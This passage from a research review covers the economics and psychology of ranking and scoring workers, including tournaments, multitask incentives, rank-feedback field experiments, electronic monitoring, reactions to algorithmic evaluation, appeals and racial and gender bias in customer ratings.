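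If each worker's luck has a standard deviation of 10 items, one more item raises the chance of winning by 1/(2 × 10 × √π), or 2.8 percentage points. With $100 between the prizes, that item is worth $2.80 to the worker. Doubling the standard deviation of luck halves the item's value to $1.40, but the employer can restore the incentive by raising the difference between the prizes to $200. An unreliable ranking can therefore still motivate workers if that difference is large enough, so an employer may be satisfied with a ranking that workers rightly consider inaccurate.

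Ranks are useful when it is easier to see who did more than to measure how much each person did. They also cancel out shocks that affect everyone equally. If a fault slows the whole building by 10 items an hour, the share of workers missing the 93.3 target rises from 25% to 63%, but the ranking stays the same.

Comparing two workers adds the other person's luck to the measurement. If individual luck has a variance of 100, the difference between two workers' scores has a luck variance of 200. Against a fixed target, the variance is 100 plus that of the common shock, so comparing two workers is less noisy only if the common shock has a variance above 100. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* proves more generally that the best individual contracts outperform the best tournament when there is no common shock, but that the tournament does better if the common shock varies enough. An employer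 can see how large these shocks are from daily averages for the whole site. It might also be able to correct for them without making workers compete, by lowering the target on days when the conveyor is slow. Ranking doesn't correct for problems that affect only some workers, such as a blocked aisle that slows three people.

Flagging the lowest 5% also gives most workers little reason to work harder. In the example with 1,000 workers and a reliability of 0.5, speeding up by a tenth of a standard deviation cuts the risk of being flagged by about 3 percentage points for someone at the true 5% mark, but only by a quarter of a point for an average worker. The average worker may still speed up out of pride or because the rule is unclear. Field tests of rank feedback can measure this effect better than theory can.

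Contests also discourage cooperation. In a contest between two people, spoiling one of a colleague's items helps as much as producing one more. Sabotage is less useful in a ranking of 1,000 people, where a single colleague hardly affects the cutoff, than in an office team of ten where the manager must put someone last. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a 2012 report that Microsoft's best developers avoided working with other strong developers for fear of a lower rank. Microsoft, Adobe and General Electric had moved away from such rankings by the mid-2010s, but Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened theirs since 2022. The US government long banned forced distributions for its own staff, but lifted the ban for senior executives in 2025 and for the broader civil service in 2026.

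*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, by Martimort, Fleckinger and Roux, reviews five decades of research and concludes that either competition between workers or collective pay can be best, depending on the organisation.

### Work that the score leaves out

Paying for measured work can draw effort away from work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test results. They may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise neglect quality or mistreat shared machines.

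If the measured part of the job has no measurement error, the best reward for one more unit is

value of that unit − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × amount of unmeasured work it displaces).

Suppose one more packed box is worth 20 cents to the employer, and packing it displaces a tenth of a damage check worth $1. The best bonus is 20 − 10 = 10 cents a box. If each box displaces a fifth of a check, the best bonus is zero. The bonus should be smaller when the measure is noisy and workers dislike risk. But if packing and checking make each other easier, the best bonus can be more than 20 cents.

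Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that fixed pay can be best even when the employer has a usable measure. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The builder finds effort on speed and effort on detail equally tiring. Any bonus for speed would draw all the effort to speed, so the homeowner is better off paying a flat fee.

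This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and divide it as asked. If they would do nothing without a bonus, the argument for fixed pay fails. The result also concerns payments that rise steadily with output, whereas a 5% threshold should mainly distort the work of people near the line, because the others gain little by cutting corners.

Employers can respond by measuring quality too, or by dividing the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that, for example, one person packs quickly and another checks for damage. Extra measures help only if the weights are right. The hospice that gave its chaplains a quarter of a point for phoning grieving relatives weighted those calls so lightly that chaplains had reason to neglect them.

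An employer could test the argument in a warehouse by raising the speed target at some sites and comparing damaged goods and returns before and after. A call centre could look at how often customers ring back about the same problem. The scoring system is a likely cause if errors rise most among workers near the threshold. If errors don't rise at all, the measured work is probably not displacing much unmeasured work.

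### When a colleague's success should count

Yildirim, an economist at Duke University, asks how much colleagues' results should affect a worker's rating. In the model, people work hard because a good rating may lead to better pay later. Each person's output is the sum of talent, effort and noise, and nobody knows exactly how talented anyone is. The employer announces how it will turn everyone's output into ratings. Other employers, or other departments of the same firm, then see the ratings and offer each worker pay equal to the talent they expect that worker to have.

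Workers who went through the same hiring and training probably have related talents, so one worker's strong result raises the estimate of the others' talent. It also suggests that the others' output owes more to talent and less to effort. If prospective employers see everyone's output, workers can partly rely on their colleagues' reputation, and they put in less effort.

An employer that controls what others see of workers' results can get more effort by choosing how much colleagues' results count in each worker's rating. If noise is independent between workers and everything follows a normal distribution, the best rule is for a colleague's success to lower a worker's rating when reliability is above 0.5 and raise it when reliability is below 0.5. The table applies Yildirim's formula to two workers whose talents have a correlation of 0.5. It shows how much the estimate of one worker's talent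 changes, in items an hour, when either worker produces ten more items than expected.

| Reliability | Worker produces ten more | Colleague produces ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| 0.50 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | +6.7 | −0.6 |

Employers learn little about a worker from a noisy score, so they give it little weight, and the worker gains little by improving it. Rewarding the team by counting colleagues' results restores some of the incentive, because the group's reputation then matters. When scores are precise, colleagues' results add little information about the worker's talent, and subtracting them helps to isolate effort.

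The table gives little support to rankings that treat colleagues purely as rivals. In a two-person contest, a colleague's item counts against the worker as much as the worker's own item counts in favour. In the table, a colleague's item counts less than a tenth as much as the worker's own, even at a reliability of 0.67.

Noise that affects both workers strengthens the case for comparing them, as in tournament theory. In the example with a reliability of 0.33, the best rule switches from rewarding a worker for a colleague's success to penalising them for it once the correlation between the two workers' noise passes 0.125. If one person's effort raises colleagues' output, as when programmers review each other's code, ratings should give more credit for the team's results. If people compete for something scarce, such as operating-room time, ratings should be more competitive.

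There is some evidence that group reputations affect pay. Yildirim cites research from Colombia, where employers rewarded graduates for their college's reputation. That reward shrank after a national exit exam gave employers a separate signal of each graduate's skill.

Yildirim also explains why firms and workers may disagree about publishing ratings. When ratings are confidential, prospective employers see only the rating of the worker they are considering, but when ratings are public, they can also use colleagues' ratings to revise their estimate of that worker's talent. The firm then has less control over what each rating reveals, so effort usually falls and never rises. Expected pay stays the same because estimates of talent are right on average, so workers prefer public ratings and firms prefer confidential ones. Yildirim sees a parallel in pay secrecy. About 60% of US private-sector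 workers say their employer bans or discourages discussing pay, although firms may have other reasons for this, such as a stronger position in wage bargaining.

The conclusion applies to workers on average, before anyone knows the results. The model leaves out embarrassment, privacy and dismissal, and it assumes that workers don't mind risk. A worker who expects to come last might well prefer confidentiality.

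Whether the model fits a workplace depends on who sees the ratings and whether they affect later pay. It probably fits offices where managers use ratings to decide promotions. It fits warehouses less well if workers soon leave and no other employer sees their scan rates, because fear of dismissal then motivates them more than reputation does. The case for confidentiality doesn't justify hiding the scoring rules from workers, because in Yildirim's model the employer announces those rules before anyone starts work.

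## Experiments: how ranking changes work and how people judge automated scores

In tournament theory, people work harder because the winner gets a larger prize. In many field experiments on ranking, the employer instead tells some workers their rank without attaching any money to it, and researchers measure what happens to output.

### Telling workers their rank

In *Rank Incentives*, Barankay (2012) studied 1,754 furniture salespeople over three years. They earned commission on their own sales, and their rank did not affect their pay. At first, all of them knew their rank. The company then stopped telling a randomly chosen group, and that group sold 11% more. Only the men changed their behaviour. A third group still learned their rank but also saw what it took to reach the top 10%, 25% or 50%, and they sold about as much as the group that was no longer told its rank.

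The effect was larger where salespeople had more opportunity to sell other brands of furniture. People who ranked lower than they expected seem to have shifted their effort to those brands. If so, the ranking reduced total work by less than 11%.

Ranking had the opposite effect in a German warehouse. Blanes i Vidal and Nossol, in *Tournaments without Prizes*, used the records of about 65 people who collected customers' orders and earned roughly a quarter of their pay from piece rates. In 2001 a few of them asked what the average hourly wage was. Management agreed to tell them and decided to give each worker their own rank as well, because two people who constantly complained about the job were among the slowest and managers hoped that learning this would quieten them, which it did. After adjusting for the size of orders and other factors, the researchers found that output per hour rose by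 6.8%. Accuracy did not suffer in the long run, and no more people resigned than before.

Part of the increase came before anybody had seen a rank. Workers knew that their results from September onward would count, but they didn't get their first ranks until November. Output rose by 2.8% in September and October and by a further 4.0% once the ranks came out. The early rise can't be a reaction to learning of a good or bad rank, so the prospect of comparison must have been enough to make people work faster.

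This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because every worker got the information at the same time, so there was no control group. Blanes i Vidal and Nossol checked the same months of the previous year and found no similar rise, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Something else that changed in September 2001 could still account for part of the effect.

The two companies may have got opposite results because a warehouse worker with a disappointing rank could improve it only by collecting orders faster, whereas a salesperson could switch to another brand. The German ranking was also unusually stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between workers' ranks in one month and the next, so a low rank was rarely just bad luck. Pay and publicity don't explain the difference, since both companies paid for output and told people their own rank in private.

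Newer trials have also had mixed results. Ashraf (2021), in *Social Conformity at Work*, ranked workers at a Bangladeshi sweater factory for five months. Steen and von Bieberstein (2019), in *Go beyond (your) average*, showed train caterers how their sales compared with the average. Romensen and Soetevent (2025), in *Does Targeting Relative Performance Feedback Improve Worker Productivity?*, sent bus drivers monthly messages comparing their driving with their colleagues'. Bernstein and Li (2026), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, gave gas mechanics in the United States a daily scorecard that previously only their supervisors could see.

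| Trial | Workers | What they saw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf | 366 knitters | Own rank only | No average change |
| | | Own rank and colleagues' ranks | Output down about 1.5% |
| Steen and von Bieberstein | 164 Swiss train caterers | Average sales, in real time | Revenue up by as much as 3.9% |
| Romensen and Soetevent | 409 bus drivers | Comparisons on specific driving habits | No change in over 800,000 trips |
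| Bernstein and Li | 123 gas mechanics, 31 of them given access | Everyone's use of time | Nonproductive time down 11% |

The 11% fall for the mechanics is only 3.4 percentage points, from about 31% of the working day, or 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Little of the saved time clearly went into productive work. Mechanics mostly wanted to avoid standing out for wasted time, and one participant said the scorecard led people to "conform, not excel". Bernstein and Li randomised by work centre, with four centres getting the scorecard and seven not, so an unusual summer at one centre could affect the result more than you would expect from the number of mechanics.

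Researchers chose several of these workplaces, or found them useful, because a low rank there was fairly harmless. The German warehouse almost never dismissed anyone after probation, and it had promoted only two of the 207 people who held the job over ten years. The mechanics had a union, and their promotions depended mainly on length of service. These conditions make it easier to isolate the effect of the comparison itself, but they also mean that the trials can't predict how people behave for years under a rule that dismisses the slowest 5%. Amazon's pause in rate discipline in 2020 provides more relevant evidence on that question than any of the trials, although the pandemic makes its effects hard to interpret.

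### Why the results differ

In the laboratory, the effect of telling people how they compare with others seems to depend on how they are paid. In *The Provision of Relative Performance Feedback*, Azmat and Iriberri gave people a task and told some of them how they compared. This raised output when people were paid by output, but had no effect when everyone got a flat fee. Workplaces fit this pattern only loosely. The mechanics changed their behaviour even though an individual's bonus could not exceed 2.5% of total pay and depended on the whole company's results. The Bangladeshi knitters earned piece rates, but private ranks did not raise their average output.

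In another experiment, people doing small online jobs were told how they ranked, but their rank did not affect their current or future pay. Barankay, in *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, found that compared with people who weren't told their rank, they were less likely to return for more work and less productive when they did. A trial that measures only the people who stay could miss the drop in return rates, and if the slowest workers leave, average productivity could even appear to improve.

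How people respond to feedback can also depend on what they believed beforehand. In *Performance Feedback and Productivity*, Awaysheh, Bonet and Ortega (2022) describe a trial they ran in a large American company's distribution centre, where workers earned individual performance pay. They argue that feedback changes a worker's estimate of what extra effort will bring. Suppose there is a bonus at 100 items an hour. A worker who thought she was at 80 and learns that she is at 97 has a reason to speed up, while one who thought he was at 97 and learns that he is at 80 may give up on the bonus. Workers in the trial raised or lowered their effort in line with this argument, and feedback had more effect at the lower end of the productivity distribution.

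This may explain some of the null results. If half the workers learn that extra effort is worthwhile and the other half learn that it isn't, average effort may not change, even though most people have changed what they do. It doesn't seem to explain the null result for bus drivers, because Romensen and Soetevent also looked for differences between groups of drivers and found none.

The effect also depends on a worker's position in the ranking, but the pattern differs between studies. The Swiss caterers, whose bonus depended on relative performance, improved most if they were just below the average, as one would expect if people near the average work to cross it. Those at the top and bottom did not improve. In *The Demotivating Effects of Relative Performance Feedback on Middle-Ranked Workers’ Performance*, a set of experiments with no financial incentive, people in the middle did worse after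 any kind of feedback than after none. In the German warehouse, the slowest third responded most strongly to the announcement, though by the end the gains were about equal across the ranking.

Public ranks can also make workers consider what colleagues will think. Ashraf's experiment compared private ranks, public ranks and no ranks in one factory. Publicly ranked knitters slowed down if they ranked above most of their friends, and slowed down more the further ahead they were. They did not slow down when they outranked people who weren't their friends, and fast workers with private ranks did not slow down either. Ashraf concludes that the publicly ranked knitters were trying not to look different from their group. They were paid per sweater, so slowing down reduced their pay.

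Ranking also made the knitters less helpful. Before it began, an observer who watched a worker for 20 minutes had about a 15% chance of seeing them cooperate with a colleague. Afterwards that chance fell by at least half in every group, and publicly ranked workers helped about half as often as unranked workers. Some of the fall across all groups may have been seasonal. But if the contest worsened the mood of the whole floor, it affected the unranked workers too, and comparing the ranked workers with them understates the harm.

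Friendship at work isn't always strong enough to have this effect. Ashraf describes an experiment by Blader and colleagues at an American trucking company, where public rankings improved drivers' performance at ordinary sites but worsened it at sites that had been through a teamwork programme. Showing names alongside results can also help people learn. *Closing the Productivity Gap* (Song, Tucker and colleagues, 2018) reports that doctors in a hospital emergency department became about 11% more productive after the department began to show them each other's results by name. The researchers think that slower doctors could now see whose methods to copy, which anonymous figures would not have shown them.

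Workers can learn more from some comparisons than from a rank alone. In a field experiment by Wu and Liang (2026), showing new employees how top performers had progressed over time reduced early departures, apparently because newcomers saw that the best workers had also struggled at first. But extra information doesn't always improve performance. In *Less information, more comparison, and better performance*, an experiment in professional sports, performance improved most when reports gave only relative figures, rather than absolute figures or both.

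Some people would rather not know how they compare. Lim, in *To Each Their Own* (2025), sets out a simple model of why:

wellbeing = value of pay − cost of effort − stress from seeing colleagues' results.

The stress depends on how well colleagues did, not on the worker's own effort, so working harder can't reduce it. The worker puts in the same effort as before and is worse off. In an experiment with 793 workers, about 15% responded this way. They preferred not to see information about colleagues' performance before a task and did no better when they got it. Others were competitive, wanted to learn from the figures or didn't care. Lim estimates that giving each type the information at the time that suits them could improve workers' welfare by up to 48% compared with treating everyone alike.

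A one-off task can't show whether the stress fades or builds up over months. *Designing Peer Information and Testing Income Targeting in the Gig Economy* (2026) is the registered plan for a follow-up on this question with about 2,900 rideshare drivers who depend on the work for income.

### Monitoring, performance and stress

Ranking workers requires records of their work, and collecting those records can affect workers even if nobody sees a rank. Psychologists call this collection electronic performance monitoring and have studied it for decades. It includes recorded calls, cameras and keystroke logs. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such studies.

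The largest meta-analysis is by Ravid, White and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, first presented in 2020. The final version, published in 2022, covers 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took. Workers' attitudes varied more, and were more positive where employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

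Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and reached similar averages:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | +0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate idling | +0.09 |

These relationships are small. If half of a workforce were monitored and half were not, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker had about a 56% chance of being more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. A small average effect can still include large effects on some people. The average also combines mild and severe monitoring, so it is weak evidence about a warehouse where a five-minute gap starts a count towards dismissal.

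Monitoring may still improve performance in some cases, even though its average effect is zero. Carroll (2006), an earlier meta-analysis, found that monitoring went with better performance, but it looked specifically at monitoring that gave workers feedback. Ravid and colleagues found no gain where monitoring had no explicit purpose. Employers may therefore benefit from using the data to tell workers something useful, and gain nothing from just collecting it.

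Monitoring can also work when there is a specific problem to detect. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Recorded theft fell by about a fifth, and weekly revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the money saved on theft. The researchers think waiting staff who could no longer steal tried to earn more in tips by selling more and serving better. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, which helps separate its effect from general trends, but the adoption was not randomized.

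Many of the studies in the meta-analyses are laboratory experiments or surveys. The experiments can assign monitoring at random, but they last about an hour and usually involve no job. The surveys cover people with real jobs, but it is hard to tell from them whether monitoring causes stress or employers monitor stressful jobs more closely. Both kinds of study link monitoring to stress, so a real effect is likely, but they provide much less evidence about its size after several years.

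### The same score from software or a manager

Workers may object both to a judgement and to its source. To separate the two objections, researchers show people identical decisions and change only the stated source.

Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people online to read short descriptions of management decisions. Some read that a manager had made the decision and others that an algorithm had. For assigning tasks and setting schedules, people thought the algorithm and the manager were equally fair. For hiring and evaluating staff, they thought the algorithm was less fair and trusted it less. They seemed to think hiring and evaluation needed human judgement.

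In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) examined why people consider algorithmic evaluations less fair. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in a real organisation. Participants thought an evaluation was less fair if it came from an algorithm. They assumed that the software had reduced a person to numbers and ignored the context, so they also thought its information was less accurate. Because the decisions were identical, the results show what people expect of software, not how accurate it is. Their expectation is reasonable when a scanner logs an 11-minute gap but not the jammed conveyor that caused it, though they would be wrong to expect better from a manager who had looked only at the same log.

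Workers sometimes consider an algorithm fairer than a person. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Some workers got their picking lists from a machine said to use an algorithm, and others got them from a person, but the same rule produced both sets of lists. Those who dealt with the machine considered the process much fairer and picked about 16 to 18% more efficiently. They may have suspected that a person would give the easy lists to friends.

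That result concerns assigning work, and Lee's participants did not object to software doing that either. But older studies favour computers for feedback too. Bernstein and Li cite a 1988 study by Earley in which people who processed mail orders trusted feedback from a computer more than identical feedback from a supervisor, and performed better after it. In a 1993 study by Kluger and Adler, people were more willing to ask a computer than a person whether they had got something right, because asking a machine is less embarrassing. How people feel about software also depends partly on the manager they compare it with. Among the gas mechanics, the scorecard had the most effect on those who felt their supervisor gave them little support.

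*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at a financial services company that used AI to analyse employees' calls and suggest improvements. The researchers varied who produced the feedback and, separately, whom employees believed it came from. Feedback produced by the AI improved performance by about 13% more than feedback from managers, but telling employees that it came from an AI lowered their performance by about 5%. The loss was smaller among employees who had been with the company longer. Hiding the source would have raised output, but it would also have stopped employees from asking how the software judged them.

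It is unclear whether people have become more willing to be scored by software since chatbots came into general use. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies of how people react to AI and to humans. On average, people preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than a person and the task did not require attention to individual circumstances. Both conditions could hold for counting the parcels a worker packs, but the second probably fails for deciding whether the worker had a good reason for packing too few. Greater familiarity with capable AI might convince people that it meets the first condition without changing their views on which tasks require attention to individual circumstances. If so, they would accept software for measuring work long before they accepted it for judging excuses.

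The studies differ in task, country and wording as well as date, so comparing them by year can't settle whether attitudes have shifted. Repeating Lee's 2018 descriptions word for word would be a better test, but it would still measure how people react to a paragraph about someone else. Readers who think a low score slightly unfair have not lost a bonus over it or received it every week for a year.

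### Explanations, corrections and appeals

Explanations and appeals can make people feel fairly treated and can make scores more accurate, but most experiments measure only whether people feel fairly treated.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 267 people consider an automated decision about a loan. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the option to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, which suggests that telling workers "a manager checks every score" may reassure them less than letting them challenge one. Similarly, staff in the British call centres minded the software less if they could easily get a score corrected.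 The loan findings may not fully apply to workers, though, because a worker has to keep working for the manager who hears the complaint, while a loan applicant deals with the lender only once.

People can see a process as fairer when they have a say, even if what they say can't change the outcome. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) set students a goal for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only after hearing that it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who spoke afterward still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. An appeal system that never overturns a score could therefore still make workers see an employer's process as somewhat fairer, at least until they notice that appeals never succeed.

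Explanations have a similar weakness. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested an app that recommended meals in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Some users got a real explanation, and others got a sentence that sounded like an explanation but contained no information. Both groups reported similar trust. The study had only 30 participants and nothing was at stake, so it can't show that workers would accept an empty explanation for a warning as easily.

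A good explanation may make a system seem less fair. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee, Jain and colleagues used an algorithm to divide goods among members of a group. Explaining the result made some people think it fairer and others think it less fair, because they could see how uneven it was. Letting the group adjust the division raised perceived fairness overall. An employer that judged explanations only by how satisfied workers were afterwards would have a reason to prefer vague ones.

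Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several ways for users to appeal against a decision by Facebook's moderation software. None made the process seem fairer than having no appeal. Trust may explain the contrast with the loan experiment. Someone reading about an unnamed lender can imagine a careful reviewer, but Facebook's users already had an opinion of the company and may have expected an appeal to be pointless. Workers know their employer at least as well, so their opinion of the employer may also affect how fair an appeal seems.

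Letting people overrule software may not correct its mistakes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that gave job applicants a test and let managers overrule the recommendation. Managers who overruled it more often ended up with worse hires, measured by how long people stayed. This finding comes from an analysis of company records, not an experiment.

An appeal differs from that kind of discretion because the worker supplies new facts and only some cases are reviewed. Suppose software scores 100 people and gets 10 of them wrong. A manager who reviews all 100 corrects 8 of the 10 errors but also wrongly changes one in ten of the 90 correct scores, leaving 2 + 9 = 11 wrong. If only 20 people appeal, including all 10 with wrong scores, a manager with the same error rates corrects 8 scores and wrongly changes 1, leaving 2 + 1 = 3 wrong. The advantage shrinks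 if people with wrong scores don't appeal because they are afraid to, don't know they can or have no evidence.

A company could measure both effects by offering appeals at randomly chosen sites. Surveys would show whether workers at those sites felt more fairly treated than workers at the other sites. To measure accuracy, independent reviewers could check a random sample of scores at every site, including scores nobody had appealed, without knowing which sites offered appeals. The trial would have to run long enough for some workers to lose an appeal, because workers who have only read about the procedure can judge only its description.

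## Comparisons between groups: are the scores biased

If men on a platform average 4.8 stars and women 4.7, customers may be marking women down, or the men may have done better work. The gap has two parts:

gap in scores = difference in the work + difference in how people score equal work.

Only the second part is rater bias. To measure it, researchers have to hold the work constant, and the strength of their evidence depends on how well they do that.

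### Holding the work constant

Raw gaps between groups are hard to interpret. *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (Zheng, 2025) used 12,799 profiles from the freelance site Freelancer.com and found that women were substantially more likely than men to get less than a perfect rating. The analysis controlled for the freelancer's country but not for the type of job. The same gap would appear without anyone treating women unfairly if women did more translation, men did more programming, and translation clients were harder to please. The racial gaps in Seattle's records of deactivated drivers are similarly hard to interpret.

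One improvement is to compare people with similar profiles. Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces* reports that Black workers on TaskRabbit, a site for household jobs, got lower ratings than white and Asian workers with essentially the same attributes. This comparison removes some differences between the groups, but profiles don't record how well each person did the work.

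An American restaurant chain offered a better test because it seated customers with each server in turn, so all servers got a similar mix of diners. Researchers linked 259,281 survey responses from 25 restaurants in 2016 to the server, the order and the shift, as one of them describes in Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality*. Diners rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the restaurant, and managers used the ratings to judge servers. After the researchers adjusted for speed of service, sales skill, experience, how busy the shift was and many other factors, women still scored 0.8% lower than men, and minority servers 0.6% lower than white servers. White women and minority servers of both sexes scored 1.0% to 1.3% lower than white men.

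At the median score of 8.75, a 1% gap is about 0.09 points. Servers' averages were so close together that losing 0.1 points moved a server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. If a manager gives the best shifts to the top half, that drop would be enough for a server to lose them.

The data did not include servers' accents or personalities, so the researchers added two checks. They compared members of the loyalty scheme with other diners, reasoning that a server's hidden faults should bother both groups equally. They concluded that customers' uncertainty about the service largely explained the racial bias but not the bias against women. They also compared servers with the same past ratings and treated any remaining gap as a sign of bias. This check is weaker because past ratings are noisy. If two groups really differed by 0.10 points and past ratings had a reliability of 0.7, adjusting for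 them would leave a gap of 0.03 even without bias.

The most convincing way to hold work constant is to have other people mark the same work. Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024), in *Decoding Gender Bias*, studied a website where programmers practise job interviews with each other over video. In about 60,000 interviews, women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. The site could also test whether the code gave correct answers, and adjusting for those results removed about half of the gap.

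The researchers then had computer science students mark code from the interviews without any video. Some students saw the programmer's first name and others only initials. Women's code did as well as men's in both cases, although the women's code had received lower marks on the website. A woman's name alone therefore made no difference, and the gap seems to have depended on the conversation. It also widened by 4% of a standard deviation for every extra 15 minutes of a session. Women might have explained their code less well, but interviewers did not give them lower marks for communication.

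Giving a human reviewer accurate figures may not be enough to correct a biased judgement. When the website let interviewers see the automatic test results before rating, everyone's ratings rose but the gap between men and women did not shrink.

### From five stars to thumbs up or down

The best-known study of racial bias in customer ratings is *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles, *Nature*, 2025). It concerns an unnamed online platform for home repairs and maintenance, which switched from five stars to a thumbs up or down without telling customers or workers in advance.

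Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the researchers had records of 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings from the United States and Canada. The figures for five-star ratings come from Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*.

| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average under five stars | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Share of ratings with five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% |
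| Estimated earnings under five stars | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| Share of thumbs up after the switch | 95.9% | 95.4% |

A difference of 0.07 stars could cost non-white workers 9% of their earnings because the platform used average ratings to set each worker's share of the price of later jobs. The platform's exact formula isn't public, but suppose workers averaging at least 4.75 stars keep 60% of the price and the rest keep 40%. If workers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, about 66% of white workers and 38% of non-white workers would get the higher share. Non-white workers would then earn about 90 cents for each dollar that white workers earned on jobs with the same price.

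After the switch, the researchers no longer observed a racial gap in ratings. Rotman Insights Hub also reports no racial gap in earnings for the same job, but it gives this result only for workers who joined after the switch. Old star ratings may have continued to affect existing workers for a while.

The study in effect compares the gap in top ratings between white and non-white workers before and after the switch to the new scale. The gap fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.5. Something other than the new scale could explain this only if it happened at about the same time and affected white and non-white workers differently.

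A thumbs up covers both good and excellent work, so the new scale could narrow the gap by hiding a small real difference in quality just as well as by preventing bias. The gap also shrank partly because ratings below the top became rarer for everyone. Under five stars, non-white workers received ratings below the top 1.27 times as often as white workers (16.6% against 13.1%). If that ratio had stayed the same after the switch, the gap would still have fallen from 3.5 percentage points to 1.1. The actual gap was 0.5 points, so much of the drop would have happened anyway.

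In the follow-up experiments, the researchers asked people online to rate identical work by white and non-white workers, so differences in quality couldn't explain differences in the ratings. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, their own account of the research, says they also measured "modern racist" beliefs, meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. On a five-star scale, people with these beliefs were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. With thumbs up or down, their beliefs affected the ratings less.

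In another experiment, participants kept the five-star scale but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. People with stronger modern racist beliefs then rated non-white workers more favourably than similar people who didn't get this instruction. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this the most interesting discovery. It suggests that the question customers have in mind matters more than the number of options. Customers who see four stars as a compliment can take one off without feeling unfair, but they can't easily justify a thumbs down for good work.

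Participants in the experiments rated invented jobs, not work done in their own homes. But together with the platform's records, the experiments are good evidence that the five-star scale allowed bias and that a simpler scale reduced it. The 9% figure is much less general because it depends on how one platform turned ratings into pay.

The result may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers studied only male workers and their data date from 2022. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* adds that nobody yet knows whether the change would reduce bias about gender, age or disability, or whether it would help in ordinary workplaces. A manager who rates the same four people every year knows more about them than a customer knows about a worker after one meeting, and may also have stronger opinions. The scale also can't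 do much about open hostility, because a customer who wants to harm a worker can press thumbs down.

Employers may also worry that a two-option scale loses detail. The researchers reply that 85% of ratings were already five stars, so the old scale separated workers less finely than it seemed to. That is true, but two options separate them even less finely. If one worker satisfies 97% of customers and another 94%, the second would still score at least as well as the first about one time in five after 100 ratings each. The researchers suggest asking several yes-or-no questions about specific things, such as whether the worker arrived on time, which would restore some detail and tell the worker what to improve.

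### Gender and stereotypes in online ratings

Studies of gender bias in online ratings disagree more. *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems* (Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) describes four experiments in which people rated simulated freelance work, such as comments on a school essay. The researchers varied the quality of the work and the worker's apparent race and gender. Participants reliably rated better work higher but showed no race or gender bias, even when the researchers made the photos larger and the names more distinctive.

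They calculated that any bias in their experiments was very likely below 0.2 stars. But the gap on the home-services platform was only 0.07 stars, so their result doesn't rule out a bias large enough to cut someone's pay. Experiments with a few hundred or a few thousand ratings can easily miss an effect that matters over a year of work.

Bias may also appear only when something goes wrong. *You drive like a girl* (Roddel, 2020) describes an experiment in which 919 people imagined a trip with an invented ride-hailing service. They rated male and female drivers equally after a good trip, but rated women significantly lower after a bad one. This difference could be hard to see in average ratings. If one trip in twenty goes badly and riders then give women 0.6 stars less than men, women's averages fall by just 0.03 stars. The effect on women's worst ratings would be much larger, and those ratings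 are the most likely to lead to a complaint or a warning.

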